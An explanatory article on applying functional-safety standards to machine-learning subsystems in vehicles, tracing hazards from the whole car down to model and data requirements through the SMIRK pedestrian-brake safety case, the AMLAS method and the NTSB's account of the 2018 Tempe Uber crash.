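# Applying functional-safety requirements for AI subsystems to the entire system, and tracing risk across its layers and lifecycle

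## Functional safety, threats and the layers of a system that uses machine learning

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control functions working correctly, including how they respond to faults. Examples include a train that brakes when its driver collapses and an industrial robot that halts when someone opens its cage. For decades, engineers applied functional safety to functions they could specify in full before building them. By contrast, the camera software in a modern emergency brake uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians. Its model is trained on example images, and no engineer wrote the rule it uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone.

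Safety engineers can't judge the risks of such a model in isolation. A missed pedestrian may lead to a death or have no consequence, depending on the car's speed, its other sensors and its driver. Engineers also can't show that the car is safe without examining the model and its training data. They therefore use the hazards of the whole product to set requirements for the model and its data, and they trace faults in the data to what the product might do on the road. Inheritance of a risk analysis means that the findings at one layer become binding input to the analysis at a higher or lower layer.

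### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary of functional safety comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard, which industry-specific standards build on. Its definitions reappear in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In an automatically controlled product, it is usually a state or behaviour of the system, such as a car braking hard for no reason. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by what people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art.

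Functional safety is only one part of safety. IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: designing out the danger, adding guards and protective devices, and informing users. Functional safety belongs to the second. If a press is too weak to crush a finger, it needs no functional safety. Functional safety matters a great deal for a press that stops when a hand crosses a light beam, because the hand's safety then depends on the sensor, the wiring and the software all working correctly.

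### Broken parts, design faults and insufficient performance

A random hardware failure happens when a physical part fails at an unpredictable moment, such as when a memory cell flips or a solder joint cracks. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and build in spares. A systematic fault is a flaw in the design. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, or a requirement doesn't cover reversing, every copy of the product fails in the same way under the same circumstances. Only a change to the design, or to the process behind it, removes the fault. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety focused mainly on hardware before programmable systems, then shifted its focus to systematic failures as software took over safety functions.

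Performance is insufficient when the software works as its developers built it to, but that is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, does not cover such cases, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. They are covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which uses the term "functional insufficiencies" and includes gaps in the specification among them.

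Errors of a trained model mostly belong here. One example comes from SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its pedestrian recognition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One requirement lets the recognition software miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The model can miss a pedestrian because the boundary it learned from the training data puts that image on the wrong side, even when the hardware works, the code is correct and the software meets its requirement.

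More generally, an engineer can call something a design fault only if there is a statement of what the design should have been, and for a trained model that statement lacks detail. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. ISO/IEC describe functions that use machine learning as "less specification-driven" than ordinary software, because they rely heavily on observation of the data.

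The distinction is less clear than this suggests. A model given the same image again will normally make the same error, and only retraining or redesign will remove it. That fits IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure fairly well. TR 5469 takes this approach, extending the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI. The automotive standards draw the boundary elsewhere. In practice the remedy matters more than the label, because a code review that would find a wrong sign in the code will not find a shortage of dusk images in the training set.

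A trained model can also fail in older ways. A flipped bit can corrupt its stored weights, and a faulty pre-processing routine can swap two colour channels. The specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), therefore covers systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements as well as output insufficiencies.

Some causes of harm lie outside the model. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give the example of an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If the specification omits hidden areas that may contain people, the car may approach too fast to stop, however good its detector is. This omission would endanger the pedestrian even if the car used no machine learning. Nolte and colleagues therefore want a single hazard analysis at the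 level of the vehicle's behaviour, done before anyone asks whether the electronics, a sensor, a model or the specification is at fault.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) identifies hazards and rates how much risk reduction each one needs. Carmakers follow the version in ISO 26262. Engineers list what a function could do wrong (brake without cause, fail to brake, brake too late), pair each failure with the driving situations in which it could happen, and rate each pair on three scales.

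Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or may be. Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, from E0 for practically inconceivable situations to E4 for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures the ability of drivers or other road users to avert the harm. At least 99 in 100 could do so at C1, and fewer than 90 in 100 at C3.

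A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals are labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary good development practice is enough. No ASIL is needed if any class is zero. The team then writes a safety goal for the hazard and gives it the highest ASIL among the situations it covers. The ASIL expresses how much rigour the goal requires in design, review and testing, not how often the brake is expected to fail.

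Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: the system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for a "ghost", something that is not a pedestrian. They judged that ghost braking can kill and that controllability is very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking. These descriptions correspond to classes S3 and C3. Exposure depends on what makes the braking dangerous. If the danger is a second vehicle following close behind, and an ordinary car is followed that closely for more than a tenth of its driving time, the exposure class is E4. The sum is then 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and ghost braking rates ASIL D. If close following were rarer, at E3, the rating would drop to ASIL C.

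The missed pedestrian gets a lower rating. Severity is S3 again, but Borg and colleagues rated controllability as high because the driver can still brake. SMIRK only assists the driver, who remains the main safeguard. If "high" means C1 and exposure stays at E4, the sum is 8, or ASIL B. In a car with no driver, controllability would fall to C3, and the same miss by an identical detector would rate two levels higher, at ASIL D.

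### Threats

A HARA of this kind covers failures and shortcomings but not malice. The draft for the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and Borg and colleagues kept security out of SMIRK's safety case because of the same exclusion. A threat is a potential deliberate action that could make the system or part of it misbehave. Exposure statistics are little help against threats because attackers choose when to act.

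Engineers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to identify possible attacks, rate their impact and feasibility, and decide which need countermeasures. In the car industry, TARA is part of the work under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021).

### Layers and lifecycle phases

Both hazards and threats need to be traced to the part of the system where something goes wrong and the time when it does. SMIRK illustrates the system layers well.

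The ML component is a trained model with its pre-processing and post-processing. In SMIRK it is a neural network that receives a camera image and marks the pedestrians in it. The AI subsystem is the part of the product that contains one or more ML components and the software directly supporting them. SMIRK's also includes a second model, which flags images unlike the training data, and a rule engine that rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The entire system is the whole product, which here means the car with its camera, radar, brakes and conventional software, and the driver. The operating context is the roads, weather and other people around the system. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. SMIRK's is limited to single-lane rural asphalt roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h,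 with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The ASIL D worked out above applies to an ordinary car on ordinary roads, because SMIRK's domain has no following vehicle that could hit the car from behind when it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

An error in the ML component has to pass through the other layers before it hurts anyone. In SMIRK, the radar reports an object, and conventional software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the second model and the rule engine check the result before the brake software acts. A false detection must pass both checks to cause ghost braking, but a missed detection gets no further check because the process stops at the detector.

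Publications use different names for these layers. Borg and colleagues call the entire AI subsystem a "component". ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, uses "AI system" for any "item or element that utilises one or more AI models", so the term can refer to a small part or a complete vehicle function. The European Union's AI Act has an even looser definition, which Nolte and colleagues complain could cover any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules.

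Risk can also be traced over a system's lifecycle. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) follows a neural network from planning through data collection, training and evaluation to operation. Labelling, in which people or software attach the right answer to each example, comes between collection and training. All phases before release make up development time, and application time is when the released model processes real inputs. A model can return from application to development, for instance when a manufacturer collects data from the road and retrains it.

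| Layer | Development time | Application time |
|---|---|---|
| ML component | Collecting and labelling images; training; evaluation on separate data | An image comes in, detections go out |
| AI subsystem | Setting the thresholds of the checks; testing models and rules together | The checks accept or reject each detection |
| Entire system | Hazard and threat analysis; integration tests | Sensors, software, brakes and driver act together |
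| Operating context | Defining the operational design domain | Actual roads, weather, pedestrians and attackers |

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. In this grid, data poisoning falls under the ML component at development time, during data collection or labelling. Its effect may stay hidden until application time, when the released model receives the inputs the attacker targeted and the entire system acts on a wrong output.

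An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, intended to make the model give a wrong output. It enters at application time, often from the operating context, for example as a printed pattern in view of the camera. It doesn't alter the training data or the stored model, but it exploits a weakness that arose during development.

### Which standard covers what

No single standard covers every layer and lifecycle stage. For cars, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's state of charge, describes how three standards apply together. ISO 26262 applies to systematic and random hardware faults, ISO 21448 also applies where a function depends on complex sensors such as cameras or radar, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds what is specific to AI. The last two differ in scope. ISO points out that an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its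 performance falls outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800.

For a long time, industries other than carmaking had little guidance on the functional safety of AI. As late as 2024, ISO/IEC wrote that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it. TR 5469, a first attempt to fill this gap, offers guidance for any industry, including a scheme that sorts AI techniques by how well existing standards fit them, but it sets no requirements. A draft specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. DIN, the German standards body, says in its entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, that engineers are to use it together with the functional-safety standard that already applies to their product. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of how to apply the specification.

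IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the first part of the third edition of the general standard IEC 61508, clarifies how its scope treats AI, human factors and security. Its requirements on deliberate attacks cover only the hazard and risk analysis.

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic control systems, any industry | 2010 edition current; final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 |
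| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | 2018 edition current; third edition in working draft |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse in road vehicles | 2022 edition current; work on a new draft began in July 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity risk over a road vehicle's whole lifecycle | 2021 edition current; second edition planned |
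| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI in and around safety functions, any industry | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles | Published in December 2024; revision due |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements and examples for AI in and around safety functions, any industry | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |

Some of the replacement standards are close and others are years away. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the new IEC 61508, whose software part will have a separate annex of IEC guidance on data-driven systems. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps to lead the working group for ISO/SAE 21434, writes in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that work on the second edition was to start in 2026 and last three years or more. ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series, but the part containing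 its general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, was registered as a project only on 7 October 2026. A team that releases an emergency brake in the meantime has to use the current editions and make its own argument for whatever they don't cover.

ISO excludes hazard analysis from ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to vehicle-level engineers, so work on the AI parts starts from requirements that others have already derived. Nolte and colleagues object that the specification requires traceability between the vehicle and AI levels but gives no method for achieving it.

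## Why requirements on an AI subsystem must also hold for the entire system

Tracing requirements between a vehicle and a model takes a lot of work. The argument for doing it runs as follows:

1. Harm occurs where the product meets the world.
2. The effect of a model's error depends on what the rest of the product does with it.
3. A trained model can be neither fully specified nor exhaustively tested.
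4. Therefore an analysis of the model alone is not sufficient, and neither is an analysis of the product alone.

### The premises

The premise about harm is close to a definition, since a detector's boxes and labels can't injure anyone by themselves.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example of stop-sign recognition in a self-driving car, where much depends on the rest of the product. The camera records many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and software behind the model updates a database of objects with each frame. One missed frame usually makes no difference, so Hawkins requires the model to detect stop signs within 80 metres in only 95% of frames.

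That figure is hard to interpret without considering the rest of the car. Misses are correlated across frames, because a branch that hides half a sign hides it in frame after frame. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a model could also detect nineteen signs in every frame, never detect the twentieth, and still score 95%. Unless a map or another sensor supplied the missing sign, the car would drive through one stop sign in twenty. Engineers can distinguish this model from one with independent misses and the same score only by following the car's whole approach to a single sign.

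ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component completely and check each refinement against the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that machine learning breaks this assumption, because a training set replaces the specification and is always incomplete. They accept that engineers can still specify a lot. For example, engineers can trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, set detailed requirements for the data, and reject any detected pedestrian more than nine feet tall. But Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable".

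Testing can't cover every condition in which the system must recognize a sign. Hawkins lists six features that vary on the road: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. With three or four settings each, they give 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304 images, but the dataset has only about 52,000. Some combinations are unrealistic and can be dropped, but each of the rest includes countless different scenes.

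Because of these limits, requirements on an AI subsystem must also hold for the entire system. With conventional software, the vehicle team can set a requirement, receive evidence that the component meets it, and rely on the specification from then on. With a trained model, the team receives an error rate estimated from a sample. It still needs to know where the errors cluster, which can only be found by examining the model and its data. The model's developers, in turn, need the vehicle analysis to know which clusters are dangerous. Testing the finished car alone would not solve this, because a weakness that is hard to find among thousands of images is even harder to find by driving.

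### Three meanings of "apply to the entire system"

Applying an AI subsystem's requirements to the entire system can mean giving every part of the product the same integrity level, stating a matching requirement for both the subsystem and the system, or verifying the subsystem's requirement again after integration. The standards call for the last two, while a uniform integrity level is one design option.

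*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, describes that option. In a "Maximum ASIL" design, engineers develop all software on a control unit to the highest safety level that any function on it needs. This suits units on which most of the software is safety-related and saves the effort of separating the parts, but it makes development more expensive and third-party software harder to include. In a "Mixed ASIL" design, parts with different levels share the unit, and engineers must show that the less rigorously developed parts can't interfere with the others. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) includes criteria for such coexistence, which would be unnecessary if every part needed the same level.

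A uniform ASIL would do little to reduce a trained model's error rate. When the ASIL is high, Salay and colleagues think more or better training data alone is unlikely to reduce the error rate enough, so they recommend fault tolerance in the surrounding software instead.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for requirements on the AI subsystem to match those on the entire system. According to Hawkins, each safety requirement on the AI must trace back to a requirement from outside the AI subsystem, an assumption or critical scenario, or a known cause of insufficient performance. The wording differs between the two layers. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle-level analysis limits missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving, while the model's requirement counts frames. These two requirements match because someone has justified the step from one to the other.

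If the AI subsystem meets its requirements only for some inputs, its developers must also report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, the model Hawkins selected reaches the required accuracy only up to a certain density of simulated haze. Retraining may raise that limit, but until it does, the vehicle team has to decide what the car should do in thicker fog.

The same specification requires developers to test the AI subsystem by itself, and then requires a separate validation that it still meets its allocated requirements inside the surrounding system. The results can differ because the conditions differ. Hawkins's training images came from German roads, while the target vehicle was meant for British roads and had a different camera. The team removed the irrelevant German signs and argued that the cameras were comparable, which validation in the vehicle can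 check.

### Freedom from interference

Mixed designs depend on freedom from interference, which the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defines as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement (quoted in Haworth, 2017, *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a system-safety mailing list). A failure cascades when it makes another element of the same system fail.

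exida, a functional-safety company, warns that the term doesn't simply mean the absence of what Part 9 calls "interference". Part 9 used that word in 2011 only for failures that spread from a part with a lower level, or none, to a part with a higher one. The definition that Haworth quotes has no such direction.

Suppose a logging routine with no ASIL runs on the same processor as the brake software. According to ZVEI, it could interfere by overwriting the brake software's memory, taking up its processing time, or corrupting or delaying its messages. Engineers can prevent some of this with a hardware memory protection unit, which blocks software from writing to other software's memory. They can detect the rest with watchdog timers and message checksums, but this works only if the system can still reach a safe state in time. The protective mechanism must meet the highest ASIL on the control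 unit. Without such measures, the software as a whole has only the integrity of its weakest part.

Freedom from interference protects the brake software from a machine-learning detector that crashes or overruns, but it can't protect the car from a wrong output. A detector can miss a pedestrian and still deliver its output on time, with a valid checksum, and without touching other software's memory. For simple data, ZVEI suggests plausibility checks, which would reject a speed of 0 km/h that arrives 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h, but no equally simple check can reveal a missed pedestrian.

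Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by developing the detector as ordinary QM software, because ZVEI rules out QM software for safety-related functions. If braking depends on the detector, the detector must have its own safety requirement, unless engineers split the requirement between redundant parts.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle, a converted Volvo, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). No sensor had failed, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

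| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
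| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, which it needed to predict where she was heading. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, for about four seconds it did not predict that she would cross the road, although she was walking into the car's path.

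An unstable classification isn't necessarily dangerous. If the software had kept the pedestrian's previous positions, it could have calculated her sideways movement whatever label it gave her, and Uber made this change after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which classified her correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The revised software included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the position history.

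The braking rules added further delay. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had introduced because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, much like SMIRK's ghost braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard in such cases just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

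Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have reached that point at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h. In practice it would have been going faster than 28 km/h, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. Most of the chance to avoid the crash had passed before the pause began.

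The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

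That left the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the vehicles. NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, which means the safeguard Uber relied on becomes weaker as the automation improves.

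The Tempe crash is strong evidence that the effect of an error depends on the rest of the system. The same classification errors might well have been harmless with a different tracking rule or with Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. A test that scored each classification separately would not have shown how much harm a change in classification could cause.

The crash is weaker evidence that trained models can't be fully specified. The software had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, but engineers could have written one, and Uber's own operator training covered jaywalkers. A competent hazard analysis of the vehicle should have found this ordinary engineering gap.

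### Components certified in advance

One objection is that suppliers already certify components, such as microcontrollers and communication software, without knowing which product they will end up in. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the component to meet them, and writes a safety manual that lists the conditions for its use.

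This practice is consistent with the argument because the supplier's certificate is conditional, and only someone who knows the entire system can confirm that the conditions are met. ZVEI requires the buyer to check that the assumed requirements match those of the actual system and that the conditions of use hold. If they don't, the buyer must add safety measures or choose another component. Volvo's brake module, for example, was part of a production car, but nobody had designed it to work with a second system that also issued braking commands.

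For a trained model, the list of conditions is longer and harder to complete. It has to cover the camera, its mounting position, the country's road signs, the weather and anything else that affects the images, including factors nobody has identified yet.

### Driving models without a perception part

End-to-end driving models go directly from sensor data to steering or a planned path, with no separate step that reports pedestrians or stop signs. A requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames therefore cannot be applied to them.

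In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning, and they assumed machine learning only within individual components when they assessed the standard's software methods. ISO 26262 relies on a stable hierarchy of parts that people can examine one by one. An end-to-end model may develop something like parts during training, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues added that in some cases such a model needs exponentially more training data. Their main reason was that the design is incompatible with the standard, and they presented no evidence that end-to-end cars crash more often.

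The industry has not followed this advice. Since 2024, Tesla has described its driver-assistance software for city streets as a single end-to-end network, and the British company Wayve develops end-to-end driving software for carmakers. The standards have not banned the approach either. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 was not restricted to particular AI methods and included an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks.

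An end-to-end driving model is only part of the entire system. The car also has brakes, tyres and often a driver, and it may have other software that can overrule the model. The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Salay and colleagues mention a similar measure, a "safety envelope" that limits a model to actions known to be safe. Engineers can therefore still set requirements for the model's driving behaviour and for whatever constrains it.

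End-to-end designs lose the intermediate layer, where a test could have shown that the model overlooks people pushing bicycles. Some designs keep part of that layer by training the whole chain together while still producing a readable list of detected objects. Without such a list, more of the evidence has to come from tests of the car's overall behaviour, where rare weaknesses are hardest to find. Companies no longer build these cars the way Salay and colleagues advised, but the difficulty behind that advice remains.

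## From a system hazard down to requirements on the model and its data

Engineers connect a requirement on a vehicle to one on a model by starting from a hazard and writing a safety goal that rules it out. They turn the goal into system requirements and allocate some of those to the ML component. They then restate the allocated requirements as measurable figures, work out what the training and test data must contain, and test the result.

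The process of deriving hardware and software requirements from a system hazard predates machine learning. As Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, engineers who follow ISO 26262 refine a safety goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the goal's ASIL. For a trained model, engineers must also set requirements on the training data, because dangerous situations are rare and the data may contain too few of them.

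Borg and colleagues published the complete chain for SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake:

| Step | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK doesn't brake for a pedestrian | SMIRK brakes for something else |
| System safety requirement | Brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Brake only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement allocated to the ML component | Identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds | Reject input that doesn't resemble the training data |
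| Measurable requirement | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | At most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| Data requirement (one of several) | Images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain | Images of other objects that can appear there |
| Test result | 3.2% missed | 0.15 false detections per 1,000 images |

In place of separate safety goals, SMIRK has a single system requirement that the car must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers both missed pedestrians (the "if") and ghost braking (the "only if").

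### The AMLAS method

Borg and colleagues organised the work with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building a safety case for an ML component. AMLAS has six stages and requires 34 artefacts, which include documents, datasets, test results and the model. Eleven are inputs. Five of these describe the system, its safety requirements, its environment, the ML component and the test scenarios, and the other six are templates for the safety arguments, one per stage. The stages produce the remaining 23.

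| Stage | What the team does | Artefacts it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the ML component must meet | Allocated requirements; argument |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into ML safety requirements and reviews these | ML safety requirements; review results; argument |
| 3. Data | Specifies, generates and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; generation log; check results; argument |
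| 4. Model learning | Trains the model and tests it during development | Development log; model; internal test results; argument |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the model on data that had no influence on its training | Verification log; results; argument |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests them together | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; argument |

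The six arguments together form the safety case. If a test fails, the team returns to an earlier stage to revise the model, the data or the requirements.

### Figures for the detector

Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operational design domain very small so that they could finish a complete safety case. Besides the limits on roads, traffic and speed, the domain assumes overhead sun, clean sensors and a pedestrian who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must also be upright; SMIRK isn't designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

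Within this domain, the detector has six performance requirements. It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position, and it must process at least ten images per second.

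Four robustness requirements add that the detector must perform as required throughout the domain and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance. These requirements contain no figures of their own, and the team checks them by calculating results separately for groups such as running pedestrians, women and children.

A detection range of 80 metres is about right for a pedestrian who stands still, because a car at 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, covers 78 metres in four seconds. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, they are about 94 metres apart four seconds before they would collide. The radar would then trigger the detector at a distance for which the detector has no performance target.

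Few of the figures were derived from the hazards. Borg and colleagues took the four-second threshold from an earlier emergency-braking design, the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and most of the rest from other studies, chiefly one by Gauerhof and colleagues on pedestrian detection at crossings. They confirmed the four-second threshold by calculating braking distances at different speeds, and checked the accuracy target in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Passing such tests can show that a system with these figures works but, unlike a derivation, doesn't explain why missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable and missing 10% is not. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) find the crossings study compelling as an illustration but object that it offers no general way to derive a component requirement from a system requirement.

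### Requirements on the data

SMIRK has twenty data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance requires, for example, that every image show a road from a vehicle's perspective. For completeness, the data must include every distance from 10 to 100 metres, every viewing angle and partly hidden pedestrians. It must also be balanced by gender and age and include images both with and without pedestrians. Accuracy requires that the box drawn around a pedestrian contain the whole person and exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10% in any dimension.

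Borg and colleagues link these to the ML requirements in a traceability matrix, a table that marks which data requirements help meet which ML requirement. The matrix also reveals gaps. The general requirement to identify pedestrians is linked to almost every data requirement, but the 7% limit on missed pedestrians is linked to only one, the requirement for every type of pedestrian. It has no link to the requirement for partly hidden pedestrians, who turn out to be the ones the detector misses most often at close range. The matrix lists no data requirement for the limit on repeated misses in five-image sequences.

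Developers who apply ISO/PAS 8800 take a similar step. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) map each AI safety requirement and each aspect of the operational design domain to requirements on the dataset. They then check for gaps against nine properties from the specification, including completeness, representativeness and independence. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night. Training and test data are not independent if neighbouring frames of the same video are split between them. The model is then tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on, so its score rises without any gain in ability. Two well-known public driving datasets have a related flaw because their training and test data include the same places. The measured performance of mapping models drops significantly when researchers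 separate the data by location.

SMIRK's data come from scripts that ran 4,928 simulated encounters with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team assigned each figure to only one dataset. The training data contained a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, while the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This separates the data more strictly than a random split would, but Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little except the clouds varies between their scenes. The evidence on false detections is especially limited, because the scenes are so similar and include only five shapes, whereas a real road has thousands of things that a detector could mistake for a person.

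### Test results

A separate company led the tests on the verification data, which contained 208,884 images. SMIRK's second model, an anomaly check that rejects detections unlike the training data, changed the results considerably:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
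| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also met the remaining two requirements easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and in the system tests it took at most 52 milliseconds per image.

SMIRK's detector, with its anomaly check, failed in 2.3% of the five-image sequences. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the test allowed 3%, and the published safety case includes no explanation for the difference. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, which is true for these sequences only under the test's looser limit.

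SMIRK performs much worse than average on two groups of pedestrians. One is people at the edge of the image, who are just entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector alone missed 165 of these 1,031 pedestrians, or 16%, and with the anomaly check the figure rose to 22%. If the 7% limit applied to this group separately, SMIRK would fail it. The detector also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres in the entire verification set, so its close-range misses were probably all at the edge of the image. The car has the least time to brake when someone steps into view close to it.

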